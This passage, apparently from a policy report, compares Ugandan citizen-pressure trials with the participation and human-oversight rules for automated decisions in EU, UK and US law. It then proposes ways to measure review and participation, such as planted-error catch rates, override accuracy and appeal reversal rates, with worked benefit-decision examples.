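*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a trial that began in 2014 and was closely modelled on the first one. It covered 376 Ugandan health centres. The main analysis uses 187 of them, comparing those that received the whole programme with those that received none of it. Each report card compared the local centre with the district average. About 100 people attended a typical community meeting, and about 50 later met with the staff to draw up a "social contract". Facilitators returned every six months to check on progress. The researchers followed 7,288 households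 for an average of 20 months after the programme began.

Child mortality did not fall on average, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small reduction. Other measures of health didn't improve either. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction both rose slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For instance, health centres in the programme were less likely to run out of important medicines. But villagers didn't monitor the staff any more than before, so the improvement probably came from health workers responding to the programme itself.

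Raffler and colleagues think the first trial may have succeeded because conditions were much worse at the time. Uganda's child mortality had roughly halved by the second trial. Among the centres in the second trial where mortality was still high, the programme did significantly reduce child deaths. They also compared their results with similar trials elsewhere:

| Trial and starting year | National under-five deaths per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure? | Fewer child deaths? |
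|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |

In Sierra Leone, child deaths fell even though citizens put no more pressure on clinics. More people used the clinics, as in the first Ugandan trial, and this may have mattered more than any pressure on staff. A handful of trials in different countries can't establish why deaths fell, but a programme can save lives without working as its designers intended.

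The second trial also gave villagers little power. They could complain to a nurse who didn't turn up for work, but they couldn't discipline or replace her. Government health officials could, and where they attended the meetings, the improvement in treatment was nearly twice as large. Their attendance wasn't randomised, so they may have chosen to visit places that were improving anyway. Still, it would make sense for a health worker to pay more attention to a district official than to a villager with a report card.

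### What carries over to AI

The second Ugandan trial gave villagers information and meetings but no means of forcing anyone to act, so it is weak evidence about participation that comes with a veto or a vote. But many AI projects give people about as much power as those villagers had, and some give less. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a workshop or an advisory panel will reduce harm just because people attend and speak their minds. The home-care app and Smart Check also support this doubt.

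Blame is also hard to assign in both settings. A villager who finds no medicine at the clinic can't tell whether the staff stole it or the government never sent it. A claimant who is wrongly refused may not know whether the caseworker, the software, the data or the law was at fault. A panel with access to test results would have a better chance of finding the cause than claimants who see only their own letters.

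The link with baseline conditions may also carry over, although this is more speculative. Smart Check underwent bias tests and several outside reviews before its pilot. Claimants might prevent more harm by reviewing a system that nobody has examined. Australians could have done this with Robodebt if the government had asked them how they earned their income.

Other parts of the Ugandan evidence don't transfer to AI. Better health care depends on staff making an effort every day, so villagers would have to keep up the pressure for years. But one correction to a software rule can help everyone the rule affects, and a single well-informed claimant might be enough to prompt it, so the failure of citizen pressure in Uganda is less discouraging for AI. However, the clinics seem to have saved lives partly by attracting more patients, and scoring more applications with fraud software doesn't improve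 anyone's health or income.

In the environmental cases, as with AI, people can object before anything gets built. But a model, unlike a highway, can change considerably after the public has commented. Amsterdam's council had stopped taking part by the spring of 2022. The city later reweighted the training data, changing which applicants the model was likely to flag.

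## What the law requires of oversight and of participation

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city but not stop it, and most laws on automated decisions give affected people no more power than that. A law can entitle people to be informed about a decision, to be heard before or after it, or to have it reviewed, but laws rarely entitle them to take part in making it.

The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules, in two main laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems and sets strict rules for those it classes as high-risk, including those that assess benefit claims, job applicants and borrowers.

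### Review under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a benefits agency buys software to assess claims, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

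- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

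Neither article entitles a claimant to have their own case reviewed, sets a minimum time per case, or sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and an agency that gives a trained caseworker 15 seconds per file would probably cite that freedom.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

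### The postponement

None of these oversight duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reasons the regulation gives for the delay are that the technical standards weren't ready and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. It didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

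The rules won't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency could therefore start using new software in November 2027 and have more than two and a half years to meet the oversight rules, while a private employer with an unchanged system might never have to meet them.

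The omnibus also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Organisations had to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to support the development of that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to move the duty to governments, but the final text leaves it with organisations. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that the EU's data protection authorities opposed the Commission's plan and were also concerned about the postponement.

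The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus from the opposite side, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic. The second point is fair for the oversight articles, since companies will eventually face the same text. But the 16-month delay matters to anyone whom an unsupervised system wrongly refuses in the meantime.

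### What makes oversight meaningful

The AI Act calls for effective oversight without defining "effective". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, proposes a definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It describes oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and as effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

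The EDPS adopts the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, but puts much of the responsibility for meeting them on the organisation, which should give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions and training that includes examples of the system's failures. Reviewers also need to know that overriding the system won't get them into trouble. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

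The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and apply safeguards to match. It warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system. It also wants affected people to have a say in the design and a way to report errors afterwards, and asks organisations to tell them what changed as a result.

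The EDPS's advice is more demanding than the AI Act, particularly on time and the freedom to override. But the EDPS states that it isn't interpreting the law, so a benefits agency can't be fined for ignoring the advice.

### Contesting a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, they can therefore insist on being heard and on having a human review the refusal.

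A benefits claimant may have less protection. Governments usually authorise automated benefits decisions by law, and Article 22 requires such a law to include suitable safeguards but doesn't list them.

Article 22(3) applies only to solely automated decisions, so it doesn't apply if a caseworker genuinely considers the software's recommendation before refusing a claim. Adding a reviewer can therefore remove a right to contest, although the claimant may still have an ordinary appeal. To prevent abuse of this rule, EU regulators' guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this exclusion further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

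The AI Act covers decisions that people make with AI as well as those AI makes alone. Under Article 86, someone who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

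It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act's general starting date under *Article 113* was 2 August 2026, and the omnibus didn't postpone Article 86. But Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, which the omnibus did postpone. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the whole Act, not only the oversight duties, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to any system in use in December 2026. A claimant could reply that lawmakers chose which parts to delay and didn't include Article 86. The dates favour the claimant, but the wording of the exemption favours the deployer, so a court may have to decide.

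According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), consumer organisations can now bring collective actions to enforce the Act. These provisions took effect on 27 July 2026 and are likely to help borrowers more than benefits claimants, because the EU's rules on collective actions deal with businesses and their customers.

The Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill. In April 2026, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* predicted that this bill would follow the standard, slower timetable. In *KI*, the privacy group noyb has since attacked a leaked negotiating proposal from Ireland, which took over the EU Council presidency in July. Governments were therefore still negotiating well after the AI omnibus had passed, and the existing Article 22 remained in force.

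### The UK's test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate significant decisions on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records. Organisations that do so must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

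These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from their data. Approving every refusal without reading it should not count as meaningful involvement, so the claimant would keep the safeguards. But a claimant who receives a signed letter can't see how the caseworker handled the case.

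The UK allows more automation than the EU but also extends the three rights in Article 22(3) to decisions authorised by law. This could be better for a benefits claimant than a general prohibition with an exception that covers their case.

### Consulting people beforehand

An organisation must assess the effects before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", which gives them at most a right to be heard. The organisation can limit this consultation to protect commercial or public interests, or security. In their guidance, regulators ask organisations to record why they didn't consult anyone, or why they went against the views they received, but organisations don't have to publish the assessment.

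The AI Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty, in *Article 27*, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, the risks, the oversight arrangements, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't have to consult the people affected.

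The Act mentions consultation only in its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's aims without creating duties. Recital 96 suggests that deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The omnibus postponed the assessment to December 2027 and let organisations reuse parts of the one they carry out under the GDPR, but it didn't strengthen the wording on consultation. Reuse saves paperwork and lets an agency that has already consulted claimants carry their views over, but it also lets an agency that hasn't consulted them reuse its earlier work without doing so.

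Workers are in a slightly better position. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. This is only a right to be informed, but Recital 92 says it doesn't replace stronger duties in other laws, such as the EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees.

National law can go much further than the AI Act. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Employees had this legal right to influence decisions long before the Act.

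### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires both human review and consultation for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so the rights a courier can enforce depend on whether and how their country has done so.

Suppose a delivery app's software concludes from location data that a courier faked a delivery. The software may not suspend the courier's account, because the directive requires a human to make that decision. The platform must give the courier written reasons for the decision and a contact person to discuss them with. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

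Under the Platform Work Directive, reviewers must have the authority to override automated decisions. The platform can't dismiss or punish them for doing so, which protects reviewers who might otherwise be afraid to disagree. The AI Act also requires that reviewers have authority, but it doesn't include this protection.

Workers' representatives take part in an evaluation of the system's effects at least every two years. Platforms must inform and consult them before introducing such a system or changing it substantially. The representatives can call in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned. They have a right to be heard but cannot veto the platform's decision. Some of these consultation rights apply only to employees, although the right to a review also covers the self-employed.

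### The United States

United States federal law gives people no general right to human review of AI decisions, but older laws provide similar protection in some cases. The Social Security Act of 1935 requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. A claimant in Colorado can therefore appeal a denial whether or not software drafted the agency's questions.

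In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-21, on federal agencies' own use of AI. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect access to benefits, or stop using it. The practices include training and human oversight. Where appropriate, agencies must also provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. A later administration can replace the memo without asking Congress, just as M-25-21 replaced one from the previous administration.

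Some states have created rights against companies:

- Minnesota's privacy law has, since 31 July 2025, let people question the result of profiling behind a significant decision and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could do to get a different result. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated, though not necessarily by a human.
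- California has, since 1 January 2025, required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary. AI may assist but may not deny, delay or change care on that ground.
- California's privacy regulations set 1 January 2027 as the date by which businesses must comply with rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. People can generally opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision.

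California's regulations define human involvement more precisely than the UK's Act. The person involved must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that only has someone sign the decision would still be subject to the rules.

### Why the law asks more for oversight

The table summarises what each of the main provisions gives the people affected.

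| Provision | What people get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: oversight | A supervised system, but no individual right to review | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26: notice to workers and people subject to decisions | Informed | Postponed, as above |
| AI Act, Article 27: rights assessment | No right to be heard | Postponed to December 2027 |
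| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Informed | In force since August 2026, but its reach is uncertain |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Heard and reviewed | In force |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Heard, where appropriate | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Informed, heard and reviewed | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | Informed, heard and reviewed | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| German works council rules | A share in the decision | In force |

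The text of the AI Act requires much more for oversight than for participation. Providers must make five specific abilities possible and deployers must assign qualified people, but the Act only mentions consultation as something they "could" do. Breaking the deployer's duties in Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act's list of offences at that level doesn't include Article 27 or Article 86. The GDPR is more balanced because it gives individuals rights after a decision, though its duty to consult people beforehand is also weak. For now, however, nobody can enforce Article 14, while a European borrower can enforce the right to contest an automated refusal.

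The difference partly reflects how the AI Act began. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's first proposal placed duties on organisations and gave affected people no individual rights or remedies. The Act follows the model of product safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements before selling it. An inspector can more easily check whether a system has a working stop button than whether an agency listened to claimants with an open mind.

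Lawmakers may also worry about cost, especially for small companies. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package that includes the AI changes and was promoted as saving €5 billion by 2029. Consultation can expose trade secrets or help fraudsters learn how a system selects cases. Elected politicians may object to giving a claimants' panel a veto over benefits policy that a parliament has approved.

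Another problem is deciding who should speak for the people affected. Workers often have unions or elected councils, which may explain why participation rights are strongest in labour law. Benefits claimants and borrowers seldom have anything similar.

These reasons support denying people a veto more than they support not consulting them. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected groups in the rights assessment as far as possible. These representatives, who could include equality bodies and consumer protection agencies, would have had six weeks to respond. Lawmakers left this requirement out of the final Act, although it offered a practical way to consult people who have no union.

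## How to measure whether the human role is real

Because the AI Act doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch, organisations and inspectors have to decide how to test oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. The first is to use a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that someone has told the reviewer about automation bias. This takes little effort, but a reviewer who passes every item may still miss every error. The second is to watch reviewers at work and count the errors they detect and correct. This takes expertise, and the results may not apply to another office or to the next version of the software. One compromise the paper suggests is to use a checklist first and run tests where its results are unclear. But a clear checklist result can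 also be wrong, so auditors should test some of those cases too.

### Planted errors

To measure review, an agency can slip files with known errors into the reviewers' queue:

catch rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors shown

Airports test their X-ray screeners with software that projects a picture of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the projected items also did better in the covert tests, so the projections measured a real skill.

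However, the projections overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of the projected items. Some projections look artificial, and screeners may recognise those they have seen before. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it planted crude errors, such as a claimant born in 1850. It would also learn nothing about errors that nobody thought to plant. Officials who thought Robodebt's income averaging was sound would never have planted one of its debts as an error, so claimants and their advisers should help choose the errors.

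A fair score also takes many tests. About 100 projections per screener were enough for a rough comparison. For decisions that affect a screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a more reliable score, which required between 159 and 324 projections. If an agency planted errors in 3% of files, a caseworker who reviewed 40 files a day would need more than 80 working days to see 100 planted errors. Pooling everyone's results would give the agency a figure for the whole office much sooner.

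A reviewer can catch nearly every error by rejecting nearly everything, so the agency should also include files that it knows are correct:

false-alarm rate = correct files wrongly changed ÷ correct files shown

The airport's software couldn't supply this figure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests AI models as overseers instead of people, uses a 99% catch rate and a 58% false-alarm rate to explain its measures. It also counts "right-reason" catches, in which the overseer identifies the actual fault. A caseworker who sends back a refusal letter because of a spelling mistake, without noticing the unpaid wages, hasn't made a right-reason catch.

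### Whether overrides are right

ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. A low override rate proves nothing by itself, because the reviewers may be missing errors or the software may be making very few. A plausible rate doesn't prove much either. If software gets 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 4% of them. Someone who overrides 4% at random has the same rate, but corrects about 16 errors and spoils about 384 correct decisions. A more useful measure is:

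override accuracy = overrides that corrected an error ÷ all overrides

Someone has to determine which overrides were right, ideally an experienced colleague who decides each case without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's. This is feasible for a claim about unpaid wages but harder for fairness, which, as Langer and colleagues point out, has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. A reviewer who overrides only one obvious mistake will be right in 100% of overrides, so the agency also needs the catch rate, which is the share of the system's mistakes that the reviewer overrides.

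Monitoring overrides can discourage them. This is another reason why advisers at Poland's job centres rarely overrode the algorithm, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). They learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check and they would have to "explain themselves". The authority still recommends tracking overrides as a starting point, along with planting misleading outputs and having staff decide some cases without the algorithm. Publishing results only for the office as a whole could make staff less afraid, but would make it harder to see who needs training.

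Errors found later provide another check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they found each defect in AI-generated work during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use. A benefits agency could do the same with the errors that appeals and audits uncover. It would have to keep the amount of auditing constant, because extra audits find more late errors even if review hasn't changed.

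### What users add, and when they trust the system

For users who steer a system, the question is what would have happened without them:

gain from steering = quality with the user's input − quality without it

An organisation can save the system's first output and have someone score it and the final version without knowing which is which. If the user changed the goal or the plan, the system has to redo the task without that change to produce a version for comparison. Counting edits isn't enough, because an edit can make the result worse. Comparing edited outputs with unedited ones isn't fair either, since people probably edit the worst ones. The scorer also needs to know what the user wanted, or the charity manager's accessible hall may just look expensive.

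Trust calls for a similar comparison. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and distinguishes this from merely relying on AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, and measures how often they then accepted its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a rough measure of whether their trust is justified:

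reliance gap = share of correct advice accepted − share of incorrect advice accepted

Suppose a caseworker initially disagrees with the software in 50 cases, and the software is right in 30 of them. She ends up accepting its answer in 24 of the 30 cases where it is right (80%) and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. Her overall acceptance rate of 72% doesn't show this gap. The gap is zero for someone who always accepts the software's answer and for someone who never does. The measure leaves out cases in which the caseworker and the software initially made the same mistake, and it describes only one version of the software. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically make a system more or less trustworthy and measure how much people rely on it, much as the heart-sound trial did.

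### Appeals

Contestation needs at least two rates, which together give the share of refusals that appeals correct:

appeal rate = appeals ÷ refusals

reversal rate = successful appeals ÷ appeals

share of refusals reversed = appeal rate × reversal rate

American health insurers must publish some of these figures for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before the insurer will pay for certain treatments. The first results were due by 31 March 2026 and cover requests whether or not AI was involved. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, which offers private plans mainly to older people. They reversed 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace.

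A reversal rate can mislead without the appeal rate. One insurer published the counts for non-urgent requests in Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* and *2025 MEDICAID CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, from which the percentages follow:

| | Medicare plan | Medicaid plan |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 2,461 | 1,825 |
| Appeals | 152 | 1,027 |
| Appeals won | 147 | 461 |
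| Appeal rate | 6% | 56% |
| Reversal rate | 97% | 45% |
| Share of denials reversed | 6% | 25% |

Medicare patients won nearly every appeal, but so few appealed that the share of denials reversed was a quarter of the Medicaid plan's. The counts don't show why so few appealed. A high reversal rate is also ambiguous. KFF notes that the insurer may have been wrong or the first request may have lacked a document. Most insurers don't have to publish counts, so one that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. CMS (2026), the federal agency that oversees these programmes, has proposed requiring counts, including the number of urgent requests still denied after an appeal.

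Wrong denials are hardest to measure among people who never appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of denials were appealed and that 80.7% of those appeals fully or partly reversed the denial. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of denials. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), so about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The share of these that were wrong may be lower than 80.7%, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An agency can estimate that share by deciding a random sample of unchallenged denials again. It can also check whether some groups, such as people who speak another language at home, appeal less often.

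Some people don't realise there is an automated decision to challenge. In a survey reported in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights*, only 39% thought that repeated rejections by large employers probably reflected algorithmic decisions.

How long people wait also matters. The insurers took a median of about one day to reach a first decision, but this excludes any appeal. A benefits agency should count the days from the refusal until the claimant has the money. It should also report the slowest cases, because the median can be short even when some claimants wait six months.

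### Whether anyone's input changed the design

For participation in design, the basic measure is:

influence rate = inputs that changed a decision ÷ inputs received

An influence rate, the share of participants' suggestions that an agency accepts, means little without the agency's recorded reasons for each refusal. An agency could accept nine suggestions about the colour of its dashboard, refuse one to scrap the fraud score, and report a rate of 90%. It could also credit participants with changes it had already planned, unless it published its draft before consulting them. A low rate isn't always bad, because participants may contradict one another or ask for something illegal.

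Mushkani sets out the minimum that a record of participation should contain. For a claimants' panel that helped set a fraud threshold, it might look like this:

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Stage | Setting the threshold, before launch |
| Participants | A claimants' union and two advice centres |
| Decision points influenced | Threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Mechanism | The panel votes, and the agency must adopt the result or publish its reasons |

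Mushkani classifies a record as "documentation-insufficient", rather than accepting the claim of participation, if it omits the stage of participation, its mechanism or its influence on decisions. A complete record doesn't guarantee good participation, since an agency could fully document a trivial change. But a complete record would have made Amsterdam's account of Smart Check harder to misread, because the council's request to end the project would have appeared next to the variables the city removed.

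### Ten thousand decisions

Invented figures can show how these measures fit together. Suppose software makes 10,000 benefit decisions and gets 400 wrong, which the agency knows from a random audit like Colorado's. Reviewers catch 30% of the errors, or 120, and leave 280. Of the people affected by those, 10% appeal and 60% of them win, which corrects about 17 more. About 263 wrong decisions stand:

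errors that stand = errors × (1 − catch rate) × (1 − appeal rate × reversal rate)

= 400 × 0.7 × 0.94 ≈ 263

Now suppose claimants who help with the design get the agency to remove a rule that causes half the errors. The same steps leave 200 × 0.7 × 0.94 ≈ 132. Changing the assumptions gives different results:

| Change from the starting point | Wrong decisions that stand |
|---|---|
| None | 263 |
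| 20% of wronged people appeal | 246 |
| Claimants remove a rule behind 10% of errors | 237 |
| Reviewers catch 50% | 188 |
| Claimants remove a rule behind half the errors | 132 |
| Reviewers catch 80% | 75 |
| Reviewers catch 80% and claimants remove the rule behind half the errors | 38 |

Reviewers would have to catch 65% of errors to match the effect of removing a rule that causes half of them, but only 37% if the rule causes a tenth. Better review therefore prevents more errors when the errors have no common cause, or when the agency can greatly raise the catch rate.

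These figures assume that reviewers catch the same share of every kind of error. If reviewers follow the faulty rule themselves, all 120 errors they catch come from the half that the rule didn't cause, and removing the rule leaves only about 75 errors uncorrected. If all 120 come from the faulty rule, removing it leaves 188, because reviewers were already correcting many of the errors it caused. An agency can find out which case is closer to the truth by planting both kinds of error.

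Wrong overrides can cancel most or all of the benefit of review. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. Suppose the reviewers also wrongly change 1% of the 9,600 correct decisions. They fix 120 errors and create 96, leaving 24 fewer errors before any appeals, with an override accuracy of 56%. Once the faulty rule is gone, the same reviewers fix 60 errors and create 98, which is worse than no review. An agency that improves its software may therefore need to limit review to doubtful cases. This calculation gives all errors equal weight, although a wrongful refusal can leave someone homeless and a wrongful payment may cost the agency a few hundred pounds.

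Review and participation also take time. At three minutes per decision, review takes 500 hours and prevents about 113 lasting errors, or one for every 4.4 hours of review. Review may take longer if reviewers redo the AI's work, as the graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops tended to do. The amount of review needed also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems of almost equal accuracy that needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability.

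If a claimants' panel and its support staff spend 200 hours and find the rule behind half the errors, participation takes about 1.5 hours per error prevented, and the benefit continues with the next 10,000 decisions. But if the panel has a one-in-four chance of finding the rule, the expected time for the first 10,000 decisions rises to about six hours per error prevented, which is more than review takes. If the agency doesn't pay the claimants, its accounts will leave out their hours.
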